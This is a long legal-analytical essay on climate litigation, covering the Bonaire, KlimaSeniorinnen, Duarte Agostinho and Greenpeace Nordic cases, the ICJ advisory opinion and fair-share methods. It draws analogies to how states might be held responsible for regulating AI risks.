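The Dutch government announced on 10 April 2026 that it would appeal the ruling in the Bonaire climate case. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Staat gaat in hoger beroep tegen uitspraak klimaatzaak Bonaire*, the climate minister objected, among other things, that UN bodies already regulate international aviation and shipping. In *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute …*, the law firm Jones Day writes that it does not expect a ruling before the end of 2027.

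The government also asked The Hague Court of Appeal to suspend the ruling during the appeal. The court largely refused on 24 November 2026, according to *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The state must have its targets in law by 28 July 2027, probably before it knows whether its appeal has succeeded. On 4 December, ministers informed parliament of the decision and the next steps in the appeal in a letter available through 1848.nl's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026).

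The Hague Court of Appeal let the state leave out international aviation and shipping. As Dagblad010 explains, Greenpeace had made no demands about those emissions, so the lower court should not have included them in its order. That reason leaves open whether they belong in a fair Dutch share. But in practice, leaving them out closes much of the gap between the Dutch target and the supposed UN minimum. The state could now try to make its 55% target binding, add targets for later years and defend the result as sufficient. It would still have to explain the country's emissions per person.

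### The objection to the legal basis

De Jong and Van Asselt think the judges found obligations without a clear legal basis. The Sharm el-Sheikh plan is not legally binding, and in it governments only "recognize" that the world needs a 43% cut. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has accepted that such conference decisions sometimes bind states or help to interpret treaties, but the Dutch judges did not work through that court's reasoning and treated the plan much like a treaty. In their view, the judges were also too quick to find obligations on aviation and shipping. The UN climate convention says that climate policies "should" cover all economic sectors, which does not require targets for every sector.

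This is a serious objection to the 43% minimum. It is stronger than the similar complaint about *Urgenda* because the 43% is a global average, while the range in *Urgenda* at least concerned developed countries. The objection is weaker against the criticism of Dutch emissions per person. The climate treaties themselves refer to equity and to leadership by developed countries, so the judges could ask the state to justify its share without treating the conference plan as law.

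### Reviewing a state's reasons

De Jong and Van Asselt describe the Bonaire ruling as a negative determination, in which the judges found the Dutch targets insufficient without deciding what would be sufficient. A court can logically do this, just as an auditor can reject an expense claim that has no receipts without knowing what the trip should have cost. Even *Urgenda* worked partly this way, since one reason the state lost was that it could not justify abandoning its 30% goal.

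The approach helps claimants in practice, because a defendant can attack the science behind a precise figure. The environmental group Milieudefensie wanted the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45%. Its claim over emissions from Shell's products failed on appeal, and uncertainty about the right percentage was crucial to that outcome. Such uncertainty played no substantial part in the Bonaire case.

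But reviewing a government's reasons may only postpone the hard question of whether its targets are good enough. If the Netherlands adopts new targets and Greenpeace thinks them too weak, another court will have to decide, and De Jong and Van Asselt doubt that the judgment gives it enough guidance. That court could not impose a specific cut either, because the Bonaire judges dismissed Greenpeace's claim for one. A government might also learn to justify the same policy better. Germany's experience is more encouraging, since its parliament went beyond what the judges required, but a Dutch government under pressure from politicians who resent climate rulings may do the minimum.

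This approach is attractive for AI because nobody would need to calculate a global quantity of risk. A claimant could ask a government how it decided what to spend on testing models or inspecting data centres, and why it regards that as its share. Judges would still need a standard to compare the answer with. The judges in the Bonaire case had UN agreements, Dutch law and science that neither side disputed. They conceded that in most lawsuits a state whose actions make so little immediate difference would win, but made an exception because of the complexity and undisputed seriousness of climate change. They also excused Greenpeace from proving that better policy had a real prospect of limiting the harm.

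Someone suing over AI could not count on any of these concessions. The most useful evidence would probably be the government's own papers, such as an official warning that ministers ignored or a safety commitment they dropped without explanation.

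## Which reasons for a national share stand up in law

The judges in the Bonaire case faulted the Dutch state for failing to explain its share, but they gave little guidance on what a good explanation would be. Under the Paris Agreement, each state regularly sets its own climate pledge and has to explain why it considers the pledge fair and ambitious. The agreement provides no way to decide whether an individual state has pledged enough, so governments tend to pick the reasons that suit them.

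In *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) examined the 168 pledges that states had submitted by the end of 2020. They recorded the reasons states gave for their shares and checked whether a recognised principle of international environmental law supports each one. Some of these principles are binding, while others only guide how lawyers interpret the rules. A state that relies on an unsupported reason therefore has a weak legal argument, but it has not necessarily broken the law.

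### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The researchers relied mainly on four principles. Sustainable development, which 136 of the pledges mention explicitly, means meeting present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs. The principle of special circumstances (122 pledges) gives priority to the poorest and most vulnerable states. Equity (50 pledges) is a broad idea of fairness within and between generations. States have argued most about common but differentiated responsibilities (59 pledges).

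States disagree about why some should do more than others. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments gave as the reason that states had contributed differently to environmental damage. The UN climate convention, which they negotiated at the same time, leaves out that reason and adds "respective capabilities". The Paris Agreement adds "in the light of different national circumstances". Under these two treaties, a rich state could accept that it should lead because it has the money, and still deny that it owes anything for its past emissions.

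States have also changed how they apply the principle. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed states and none for developing ones. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) describes how developed states insisted on ending that division in the Paris Agreement. States now differentiate themselves by choosing their own pledges, which makes their reasons for those pledges very important.

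### The reasons that passed and failed

The table shows how many pledges used each reason and whether Rajamani and colleagues found legal support for it.

| Reason | Pledges | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per person | 73 | Yes |
| Being a least developed country or small island state | 61 | Yes |
| Responsibility for past emissions | 37 | Yes |
| Income per person | 27 | Yes |
| Small share of global emissions | 111 | Only for the 59 that are least developed countries or small islands |
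| Doing more than before | 55 | No |
| Being in line with the state's own targets | 26 | No |
| Emissions relative to the size of the economy | 24 | No |
| The year in which emissions peak | 10 | No |
| Following the cheapest path | 8 | No |

The most common reason, a small share of global emissions, fails for 52 of the 111 states that used it. The researchers note that environmental law treats the environment as a common concern that requires all states to cooperate, whatever their size. They quote the Australian judge Justice Preston, who observed in a case about a mining project that climate change comes from many sources, each small compared with the total. The Court rejected much the same defence from Switzerland. A poor island state can still mention its small share, but the principle of special circumstances supports its claim because the state is poor or vulnerable.

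Preston's reasoning is less persuasive for AI, because AI risks do not add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do. A government with little AI activity could reasonably say that it has less to regulate.

Cost doesn't justify a state's share, because it can help states decide where to make cuts but not who should bear the burden. If the cheapest cuts are in a poor country, a rich state can pay for them there. Doing more than before isn't enough either, because a state that starts far below its fair share can improve with every pledge and still never reach it.

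The researchers also rejected grandfathering, citing the common law principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The Bonaire judges criticised it too. Regulators have used grandfathering to hand out emission permits to companies, including in the EU, which is phasing it out. But a method can make a trading scheme acceptable to industry without being a fair way to divide a burden between rich and poor states.

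### Five criteria and three invented states

Most proposals for sharing the climate effort use one or more of five equity criteria:

- **Past responsibility:** states that have emitted more over time make larger cuts.
- **Ability to pay:** richer states make larger cuts, whoever caused the problem.
- **Equality per person:** everyone gets the same allowance, as in the Swiss per-person budget.
- **Need:** states with many poor people do less, so that those people can meet their basic needs.
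- **Continuation of past shares:** each state keeps its present portion of the total. This is grandfathering.

Suppose there are only three states. Arden industrialised early, Belmar is industrialising now, and Corra is poor and populous.

| | Arden | Belmar | Corra |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (millions) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Income per person | $50,000 | $8,750 | $3,000 |
| Share of all past emissions | 80% | 15% | 5% |
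| Present emissions (units a year) | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Together they emit 100 units and have to get down to 60. They could divide the 40-unit cut in proportion to past emissions, total income, or income above $5,000 per person, which is one way to allow for need. Or they could divide the remaining 60 units by population or present emissions.

| Criterion | Arden may emit | Belmar may emit | Corra may emit |
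|---|---|---|---|
| Past responsibility | 8 | 44 | 8 |
| Ability to pay | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Equality per person | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Need | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Continuation of past shares | 24 | 30 | 6 |

Ability to pay is surprisingly hard on Corra, which has to cut more than half of its emissions because its many small incomes add up. Allowing for need removes that burden. Arden prefers continuation, Belmar prefers past responsibility, and Corra prefers equality per person. If each state used the principle it prefers, their combined emissions would be 98 units, hardly less than now.

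Of the four criteria that Rajamani and colleagues kept, equality per person has the weakest basis in environmental law. They concede that no environmental principle directly supports it, though human rights law arguably does. This is awkward because the Court, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and The Hague District Court all used equal shares per person as a benchmark. The criterion may appeal to judges because it needs only a population figure and a global budget.

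### Turning the criteria into a number

Rajamani and colleagues worked out what each state could emit in 2030 in four steps.

1. They collected results from more than 40 studies. For each state they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so that a few extreme results would not set the limits, and they gave each type of approach equal weight.
2. They removed approaches based on cost and those that relied heavily on grandfathering.
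3. They added up the highest remaining figure for every state. The total was 63 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but states could emit only 31.9 billion if warming was to stay below 1.8°C, or 23.4 billion for 1.5°C.
4. They moved every state down its own range by the same percentage until the total fitted. This took 56% for 1.8°C and 72% for 1.5°C.

They justified the last step by the duty to prevent environmental harm, the precautionary principle, human rights and the goals of the Paris Agreement. Under the precautionary principle, states should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when a threat is serious or irreversible.

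Under these calculations, emissions in 2030 would have to be around zero in the United States and Japan, and below zero in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. A state that could not cut that much at home would have to help others cut instead. Among the G20 countries, only India could emit more than it did at the time of the study.

The legal test of reasons contributed surprisingly little to these results, and most of the narrowing came from the temperature goal. Removing the rejected approaches lowered the top of the range by only a few percent for countries such as Japan and the United States. The published percentages imply that the bottom ends of all the ranges add up to roughly 8 billion tonnes, so the accepted criteria still allowed any total from 8 to 63 billion. The legal test also has little effect on the invented states. If Arden can no longer use continuation, its best claim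 falls from 24 units to 20, and the combined claims fall only from 98 to 94.

States dividing a duty to reduce AI risk could sort good reasons from bad in the same way. But without an agreed limit on total risk, they would have no equivalent of the fourth step and could be left with a very wide range.

### The Chalmers critique

In *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions*, Azar and Johansson (2024) converted the 1.5°C results into tonnes per person. The original study had given them as percentages of each country's 2010 emissions, which made countries hard to compare.

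| Countries | Emissions per person in 2019 (tonnes) | "Fair" allowance per person in 2030 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Russia, Saudi Arabia | 14.3 to 21.1 | About 5 to 8 |
| India, Ghana | 2.4 and 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| United States | 19.6 | Close to 0 |
| Sweden, United Kingdom | 5.0 and 6.8 | About −5 |

India and Ghana got less than the world average allowance of 2.8 tonnes, while some of the heaviest emitters got two or three times that average. The twenty countries with the highest emissions per person in 2010 got 7.5 tonnes on average. Cuba's allowance was minus 17 tonnes, which Azar and Johansson find difficult to understand.

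Defenders of the method can point out that it would still require Australia to cut its emissions per person by more than 60%, while Ghana could increase its own by about half. The critics also acknowledge that the method does not favour every heavy emitter, since the figure for the United States is near zero. But Australians are richer than Ghanaians and have emitted far more in the past, and none of the accepted criteria explains why they should be allowed to emit more than twice as much per person in 2030.

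Azar and Johansson suspect that some grandfathering survived in the underlying studies. Rajamani and colleagues wrote that almost all approaches start from a country's historical emissions and so contain an element of grandfathering. The invented states show how this could distort the result. Without continuation, the states must move about 57% of the way down their ranges to reach a total of 60 units. Arden gets about 12 units, Belmar 33 and Corra 15, which gives each person in Arden four times as much as each person in Corra. Three of the four remaining criteria divide cuts from present emissions, so under them Corra can never get more than the 10 units it emits now.

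Disagreement between studies can also distort the result. Suppose the highest figure for each of two countries is 10 tonnes per person, but the lowest is 6 for one and −10 for the other. Moving 72% of the way from the highest figure to the lowest gives them about 7 and −4. The second country fares much worse only because researchers disagree more about it.

The critique matters in practice because claimants have used essentially the same method in court. They include a youth group suing Sweden and the young Portuguese applicants who took 33 European states to the European Court of Human Rights. Azar and Johansson compare the emissions budget to a pie at a dinner party, where a larger slice for one guest leaves less for the others. A court that accepts the figure for Sweden therefore can't ignore the figure for Saudi Arabia.

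They also argue that the choice of criterion is a question of values for democratic debate, not one that science can settle. This objection is weaker, because Rajamani's team appealed to law when it excluded criteria. But no legal principle required the team to give each type of approach equal weight, or to move every state the same percentage down its range. The critique therefore weakens the national figures much more than the team's judgments about which reasons the law accepts. A claimant would be safer showing a court what each accepted criterion implies on its own.

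### The EU's share under several criteria

The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, an independent body that advises the EU, took roughly that approach in its 2023 advice on the EU's 2040 climate target. It compared several ways of sharing the global budget and found that under many of them the EU had already used up its fair share. It recommended that the EU cut net emissions by 90 to 95% from 1990 levels by 2040 and contribute to cuts outside the EU to make up the shortfall.

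The Chalmers critique weakens this finding less, because the board did not need to combine all the criteria into one figure. Azar and Johansson also accept that several western European countries could get negative allowances if past emissions count.

The answer still depends on the criterion. Sweden's present target is roughly its fair share for 1.5°C if emissions are divided equally per person, but falls far short if they are divided by ability to pay. If every person has an equal claim to emissions over time, the target is sufficient when the count begins in the mid-1990s or later, but Sweden has already used up its share if the count begins in the 1970s. The EU could therefore find a criterion to defend its target, but it would have to explain why it preferred that one to the many under which the target falls short.

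### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice issued its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* on 23 July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but national courts and governments take them seriously.

The judges held that common but differentiated responsibilities reflect the need to share the burdens of climate action equitably. The relevant factors include states' historical and current emissions, present capabilities and national circumstances. The judges described a spectrum, with the most developed states at one end and the least developed at the other. States that have grown much richer since 1992 fall in between, and some of them now emit a great deal and have the means to act. A state's place on the spectrum changes as its circumstances change.

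Rajamani considers this a decisive answer to the old dispute about past emissions. It is especially striking because states had carefully avoided tying their treaty duties to historical responsibility. She was external counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, so she is not neutral, but the wording of the opinion supports her.

The judges also rejected the claim that states may put whatever they like in their climate pledges. Each pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the pledges taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. These requirements don't determine each state's share. If Arden, Belmar and Corra pledge to emit a total of 98 units when they can emit only 60, the total is too high, but each state can name a criterion that supports its own figure.

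In *Cooperation Without Justice?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Matthias Petel similarly complains that the judges affirmed developed states must do more, but never said how much more or how to divide the remaining carbon budget. He thinks they stayed vague to protect their legitimacy among states that disagree deeply about who should pay. That leaves national courts to decide, and he thinks they have often chosen the least demanding criterion to avoid interfering in politics.

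### What the judges left open

Rajamani identifies several other gaps. The judges called common but differentiated responsibilities a guiding principle that creates no new obligations but helps to interpret treaties and customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. They did not say whether the principle is itself binding. They also did not make vulnerability to climate change a separate ground for treating states differently, or give criteria for deciding which states are "in between". In a separate opinion, Judge Xue counted 110 developing states in that group.

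Another gap matters more for AI. Customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm. When the judges explained how much diligence states must use, they focused on a state's capabilities. Rajamani notes that they did not say whether a state that has contributed more to the harm must also take more care. She asks whether such a rule would apply to all environmental damage or only to damage to something all states share, such as the atmosphere.

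The judges were clearer about contributions under treaties, saying that a state's past emissions affect how demanding a standard applies to its pledge under the Paris Agreement. No AI treaty in force contains such a rule, so an argument that the United States owes more because it hosts more developers would have less legal support than an argument that it owes more because it has better means of controlling them. The judges also declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle between states because none of the climate treaties contains it.

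The judges told states to work together towards concrete emission targets or a method for determining each state's contribution. Rajamani doubts that states can do this under the climate treaties. Governments have discussed such methods for thirty years with little agreement, and the five-yearly review under the Paris Agreement assesses only their collective progress.

### How a state's means change the care it owes

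The International Court of Justice called a state's capabilities a "key factor" in due diligence. A state with a strong economy, skilled people and well-developed institutions must take more care than a state without them, and the standard rises as a state becomes richer. A state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it may not be at fault for failing to take precautions. But limited means never excuse a state from making an effort or justify undue delay.

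Suppose hackers use the same AI model to attack hospitals in Switzerland and in a much poorer country, and neither government had required the hospitals to install a costly security system. Switzerland could have paid for the system and hired people to inspect it, so its failure to require one would be harder to excuse. The poorer government would still have to act, but it might meet its duty with cheaper steps, such as passing on warnings and keeping backup records.

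A state's means include its influence as well as its money. The judges drew on their 2007 ruling in a genocide case between Bosnia and Serbia, where they had said that due diligence also depends on a state's "capacity to influence" the relevant events. A state that can license an AI developer or inspect its data centre has influence that other states lack. The location of AI companies therefore has some legal relevance, even if hosting them is not a wrong in itself.

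A claimant in an AI case could borrow this reasoning fairly easily, because the judges took part of it from general international law. It would be harder to borrow their conclusion that the standard of care for climate change is stringent. They reached it because they considered the risk indisputably established, relying on the IPCC, whereas experts still disagree about many AI risks.

The judges held that due diligence also requires states to seek, within their means, the scientific information they need to assess a risk. This limits the advantage a government might gain from staying ignorant when the care it owes depends on what it knows and can do. If a court ruling on AI followed the same reasoning, a government that had the means to test dangerous models but chose not to could hardly defend itself by saying it did not know what they could do.

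## Switzerland's imports and Norway's exports

States have to agree which emissions belong to whom before an equity criterion can divide a total among them. A tonne of carbon dioxide could belong to the state where the fuel was extracted, the state where it was burned, or the state where people bought the goods made with it. Governments generally count emissions where they occur. The Court has had to consider the other two options in cases about Swiss imports and Norwegian oil and gas.

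### Three places to count the same tonne

Suppose a Norwegian gas platform burns a little of its own gas for power and releases 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A glassworks in Germany burns the rest, releasing another 100 tonnes, and Swiss shoppers buy all the jars it makes. Excluding transport, emissions total 105 tonnes.

| Method | Norway | Germany | Switzerland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial: where the gas enters the air | 5 | 100 | 0 | 105 |
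| Consumption: where people buy the finished goods | 0 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| Extraction: where the fuel came out of the ground | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| All three added together | 110 | 100 | 105 | 315 |

Under consumption accounting, the 105 tonnes are Switzerland's embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases that producers abroad release in making the goods it imports and consumes.

Each method gives the right total if every state uses it, but adding the results of all three counts the same 105 tonnes three times, for a total of 315. If each state could choose its own method, Norway and Germany would choose consumption and Switzerland would choose territory, so no state would count the 105 tonnes. Cuts can also be counted more than once. If the glassworks switches to clean electricity and nobody else buys the gas, three governments could each report the same saving of 100 tonnes.

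States dividing a carbon budget should count each tonne of emissions only once, but several states can have duties concerning the same tonne. Norway could refuse to license the gas field, Germany could tax the gas, and Switzerland could set a standard for jars. A court doesn't have to decide whose tonne it was to ask each state why it did nothing. The same goes for an AI model whose developer, data centre and users are in three different countries.

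### How imports came into the Swiss case

The applicants in *KlimaSeniorinnen* spelled out their argument about imports only in October 2021, almost eleven months after they lodged the case. The Swiss government objected that this was too late. It also pointed out that they had never raised imports in the Swiss courts, where they had asked for emissions cuts on Swiss territory.

The Court agreed to consider the argument about imports. It noted in paragraph 279 that the Swiss authorities had acknowledged in their own reports that imports made up a large part of the country's greenhouse gas footprint, an estimated 70% in 2015. The Federal Office for the Environment had written that Switzerland must record emissions abroad that result from Swiss demand. The Court concluded that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without considering these emissions.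 It also found the original complaint broad enough to cover them, since the applicants had asked Switzerland to do its share to keep warming within 1.5°C. The Swiss environment department had turned the applicants away on the ground that they were seeking to reduce emissions worldwide, which made it harder for the government to claim that the case had always been limited to emissions within Switzerland.

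If the 70% estimate is right, Swiss consumption causes about 2.3 tonnes of emissions abroad for every tonne in Switzerland. If Switzerland's "drop in the ocean" figure of 0.1% covers only emissions on Swiss soil, the country's share of world emissions could be up to about three times as large under consumption accounting. The multiple depends on how much of Switzerland's domestic emissions comes from producing exports, because consumption accounting would assign those emissions to the foreign buyers.

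### Responsibility, not jurisdiction

Switzerland also argued that the Court had no jurisdiction over emissions abroad. It said that its authorities did not directly control the factories, and that the UN climate treaties make states responsible for emissions on their own territory. It added that the Court had never accepted that a state has jurisdiction over people merely because its decisions affect them.

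The applicants replied that they lived in Switzerland and wanted it to use the powers it had there, not to do anything outside its borders.

In paragraph 287 the Court agreed that imports raised no real issue of jurisdiction. All the applicants were residents of Switzerland, so Switzerland had to answer for any violation of their rights attributable to it. The Court treated Switzerland's responsibility for the effects of embedded emissions as a separate matter, which it would examine "if necessary" along with the merits of the complaint.

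A Swiss pensioner could therefore complain in Strasbourg about Swiss policy on jars from the German glassworks, but she would still have to show that Switzerland should have done something about them. The government's argument about control failed as a reason for refusing to hear the complaint, but the government could raise it again as a defence, because a state that cannot inspect a factory has fewer ways to make it cleaner. The defence would be weaker for measures Switzerland can take at home, such as taxing the jars or buying cleaner ones for public canteens.

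### Did Switzerland lose because of its imports?

Geraldo Vidigal of the University of Amsterdam thinks the Court went much further. In *International Trade and "Embedded Emissions" after KlimaSeniorinnen* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), he argues that the judgment "appears to require" Switzerland to adopt a climate-oriented trade policy. In the version that Columbia Law School published, he writes that the judgment "all but requires" one.

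Vidigal argues that if most of a country's footprint comes from imports, its path to carbon neutrality has to deal with them. He bases this on the judgment, in which the Court considered imports essential to any discussion of Swiss responsibility and rejected the objection about jurisdiction. The Court then held that each state must define its own path, depending on the sources and levels of its emissions.

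Others also read the judgment broadly. Germanwatch's *European Human Rights Grow Teeth* (2024) presents it as acknowledging that countries are responsible for some emissions abroad, though Germanwatch is a campaign group that had submitted comments in the case and was not neutral. Bluwstein also thinks the Court endorsed responsibility for imports.

But in paragraphs 555 to 574, where the Court applied Article 8 to Switzerland's conduct, it found the failings in Swiss targets, laws and carbon budgeting sufficient for a violation, without mentioning imported goods. It used the phrase "external emissions" once, but for reductions that Switzerland planned to achieve abroad.

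The Court could easily have counted the emissions from imports against Switzerland, and the case would have been stronger under such consumption accounting. The applicants estimated that the country would use up an equal-per-person budget by about 2034, but their estimate drew on the Swiss greenhouse gas inventory, which counts emissions on the country's own territory. By a very rough calculation, if the footprint including imports were three times as large, the same 440 million tonnes would have lasted only about five years from 2020.

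The third part of Vidigal's argument is the weakest. Paragraph 547 explains why the global temperature goal is not enough to judge an individual state. Vidigal takes it to mean that cutting domestic emissions is not enough either, but the Court did not say that there. It referred to factors within a state's "jurisdiction", which fits domestic emissions at least as well as imports. And when it admitted the complaint in paragraph 283, it expressly left open how embedded emissions affect a state's responsibility.

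A reader who commented on Vidigal's article suggested a more cautious interpretation. In paragraph 443, in a passage that draws on the climate treaties, the Court wrote that each state has its own climate responsibilities "within its own territorial jurisdiction". The reader thought this might mean only emissions on the state's territory, but recognised that a state also decides its trade policy at home. Vidigal replied that the Court had been deliberately vague about how a state must deal with imports, and that it was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Paris Agreement.

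The safer reading is that the Court has held that residents may complain about their own state's imports, but has not held that a state breaches Article 8 by ignoring those imports. Its remark that responsibility can hardly be discussed without imports would still help a future claimant, particularly against a state that meets its carbon budget by buying carbon-intensive goods abroad.

### Leakage and the EU's border charge

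States with weaker rules are a problem for any territorial count because regulated activity can move to them, which cancels part of the reduction. This is called leakage. According to Vidigal, it can happen when companies move production to places that do not restrict emissions, or when buyers switch to cheaper goods from those places, even if no company moves.

If Germany taxed gas and the glassworks moved to a country without such a tax, German emissions would fall by 100 tonnes, but global emissions would stay the same. Consumption accounting would show no improvement, because Swiss shoppers would still be buying the same jars. But a weakness of consumption accounting is that Germany gets no credit for cleaning up a factory that produces only for export, although it is the state best placed to do so.

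The EU addresses leakage through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. As Vidigal described it in May 2024, the EU would charge importers from 2027 for the embedded emissions in six categories of products. The charge is meant to match the carbon price that producers pay inside the EU. As a simplified example, suppose that price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes. A European steelmaker pays €160 per tonne of steel, and the border charge adds €160 to the cost of a tonne of foreign steel made with the same emissions. If the foreign steelmaker halved its emissions per tonne of steel, the charge would fall to €80.

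The EU's border charge puts a price on the emissions embedded in imports without adding them to the EU's share of the global effort. Vidigal thinks the Court instead wants Switzerland to act directly on the foreign emissions behind its consumption. Switzerland could copy the EU's charge, require certificates showing that goods come from cleaner factories, or ban some imports.

He doesn't think trade law prevents this. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization, a state may restrict trade for a legitimate purpose if the measure really contributes to that purpose and treats domestic and foreign producers even-handedly. A Swiss charge on Indian steel could not be higher than the charge on Swiss steel with the same emissions. It is less clear whether Switzerland could target products it mostly imports while sparing equally polluting ones it makes itself.

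The fairness objection is harder to answer. Vidigal expects resistance from exporting countries, especially former colonies that emitted little until recently and see such measures as an attempt to stop them from developing as rich countries did. A border charge treats two tonnes of steel with equal emissions alike, even when the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities would treat the countries that made them differently. If Switzerland counted the emissions from its imports as its own but made poor producers pay to reduce them, it would accept a larger share only on paper. It could avoid some of this by spending the revenue on cleaner factories in those countries, but Vidigal leaves open whether trade judges would allow, or even require, better terms for poorer states.

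### Why young people in Portugal could not sue other states

On the day it ruled against Switzerland, the Court also decided *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). Six young people living in Portugal had complained that European states were failing to cut their emissions. The same seventeen judges heard both cases.

The Court accepted jurisdiction over the complaint against Portugal, where the applicants lived. It refused jurisdiction over the other states, although it acknowledged much of the argument against them, including that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions and that there is "a certain causal relationship" between those activities and harm to people abroad.

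A state usually has jurisdiction over people outside its territory only if it controls the area where they are or has authority over the people themselves, for example because its agents have detained them. The applicants proposed a new test based on control over a person's interests under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court replied that almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could then bring a case against any state in the Convention system, which would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". The applicants' EU citizenship did not establish jurisdiction either, because it gave other EU members no control over them or over Portugal.

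The complaint against Portugal also failed. Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* (2024) explains that the Court required applicants to first use the remedies available in their own country, and that it never considered the substance of the claims.

The Swiss and Portuguese cases both involve emissions in one country and harm in another, but they differ in where the applicants live.

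| Complaint | Can the Court hear it? |
|---|---|
| A Swiss resident complains that Switzerland ignores emissions from a German factory that supplies it | Yes, but whether Switzerland is responsible remains open |
| A Portuguese resident complains that Germany fails to limit emissions from the same factory | No |
| A German resident complains that Germany fails to limit them | Yes, subject to the usual conditions |

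Under these rules, a Portuguese resident cannot complain about the state with the most power over the factory, while a Swiss resident can complain about a state whose only connection with it is that people there buy its goods. Rocha, writing for Verfassungsblog, admits that a human rights court's refusal to hold states accountable for harm they cause abroad seems dismaying at first glance, but finds it predictable from earlier case law. The Court answered that this would leave no gap in protection, since each state can be held to its share. That answer is only partly convincing, because German residents can hold Germany to account, but people in a low-lying country outside Europe have no Convention state of their own to bring a case against in Strasbourg.

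*Duarte Agostinho* also supports the cautious reading of the Swiss judgment. In paragraph 207 the Court called cutting emissions at source "chiefly a matter of exercise of territorial jurisdiction". It would probably have put this differently if the Swiss judgment had imposed a general duty to regulate foreign factories through trade.

After this decision, a claim by the Swiss hospital patients' families against Germany looks very difficult, even though the attacker was a customer there. Their lawyers could point out that the Court relied partly on the diffuse nature of emissions, whereas investigators might trace an attack to one model and one user. That might not be enough, because the rule that a decision's effects abroad do not create jurisdiction is older than climate litigation. The Court had applied it, for instance, to France's refusal to bring home nationals held in camps in Syria.

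### What Norway must assess before it extracts more oil and gas

The applicants in the Portuguese case had also asked whether states are responsible for the fuel they export. Germanwatch notes that the Court did not address this question. The Court came closer to doing so in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, a judgment of 28 October 2025 that became final three months later.

In 2016 Norway awarded ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that the authorities had not properly assessed the effect on the climate, including emissions from burning the fuel abroad. Norwegian law has three stages:

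1. Parliament opens an area to exploration, after an impact assessment and a public consultation.
2. The government grants companies licences, with no formal requirement for another assessment.
3. A company that wants to start production submits a plan for development and operation. It must normally assess the environmental impact, though the authorities can waive this.

Norway's Supreme Court upheld the licences in 2020. It considered that the authorities could deal with exported emissions at the third stage or through general climate policy.

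The Court in Strasbourg rejected the six individuals' complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them severely enough, but it allowed the two organisations to proceed. It found a close enough link between exploring for oil and harm to the climate, since companies in Norway cannot extract oil without first exploring for it. It did not matter that the companies had since given up all ten licences, because people have a right to information about a planned activity before anyone knows how it will turn out. One of the areas had also been licensed again.

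The Court then set out what a state must do before it authorises an activity that could seriously worsen climate change. The assessment must be adequate, timely and comprehensive, and the state must carry it out in good faith using the best available science. Paragraph 319 adds three minimum requirements for petroleum production:

- The assessment must quantify the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel "both within the country and abroad".
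- Public authorities must check whether the project is compatible with their national and international climate obligations.
- They must consult an informed public while all options are still open.

Norway had not met this standard when it granted the licences. The Court agreed that the process was "not fully comprehensive" and noted that the ministry had apparently approved several other extraction projects without assessing emissions from burning the fuel. It warned that widespread waivers could defeat the purpose of assessments.

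The Court nevertheless unanimously found no breach of Article 8 (Heri and Jamali 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*). It was satisfied that Norway could still correct the omissions at the third stage, before any extraction began. It relied on the Supreme Court's statement that the authorities must refuse a plan if climate considerations require it. It also relied on a government assurance that new plans would cover emissions from burning the fuel, and on a 2025 ruling of the EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway. Under that ruling, national courts must remedy the effects of an unlawful failure to carry out a full assessment.

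This was generous to Norway, because the government was promising to do what the ministry had apparently failed to do in several earlier projects. The EFTA Court's ruling is firmer than a promise, but it sometimes allows an assessment to take place during a project or even after it ends. That is hard to reconcile with consulting the public while all options are still open. But the applicants were challenging exploration licences, which did not allow extraction without further approval. A future applicant whose government approved production without the required assessment would have a much stronger case.

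### Counting exported fuel without charging it to Norway

Norway's own emissions were 45 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2024, including about 11 million from extracting oil and gas. This total excludes emissions from burning the fuel it exports. The Court required Norway to know those emissions for each new production project, but did not add them to Norway's share of the global effort.

The applicants had also complained that nobody compared the potential emissions from the Barents Sea with a carbon budget for 1.5°C. The Court did not include such a comparison in its minimum requirements, although it cited by analogy the paragraph of the Swiss judgment in which it had asked states for a carbon budget. It also stressed that the case concerned only the decision-making process. A government could therefore quantify a project's exported emissions, find them compatible with its obligations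 and approve the project. Applicants would then have to argue about those obligations separately.

Limiting the duty to assessment avoids double counting, because Norway can estimate the 100 tonnes from the German glassworks without taking them off Germany's account. An assessment can also consider what buyers would have used instead of the gas, which makes no difference under extraction accounting. In 2013 the Norwegian petroleum ministry argued that gas reduces emissions when it replaces coal. If the glassworks would otherwise have used a dirtier fuel and released 180 tonnes, Norwegian gas saved 80 tonnes. If it would otherwise have used clean electricity, the gas added 100 tonnes.

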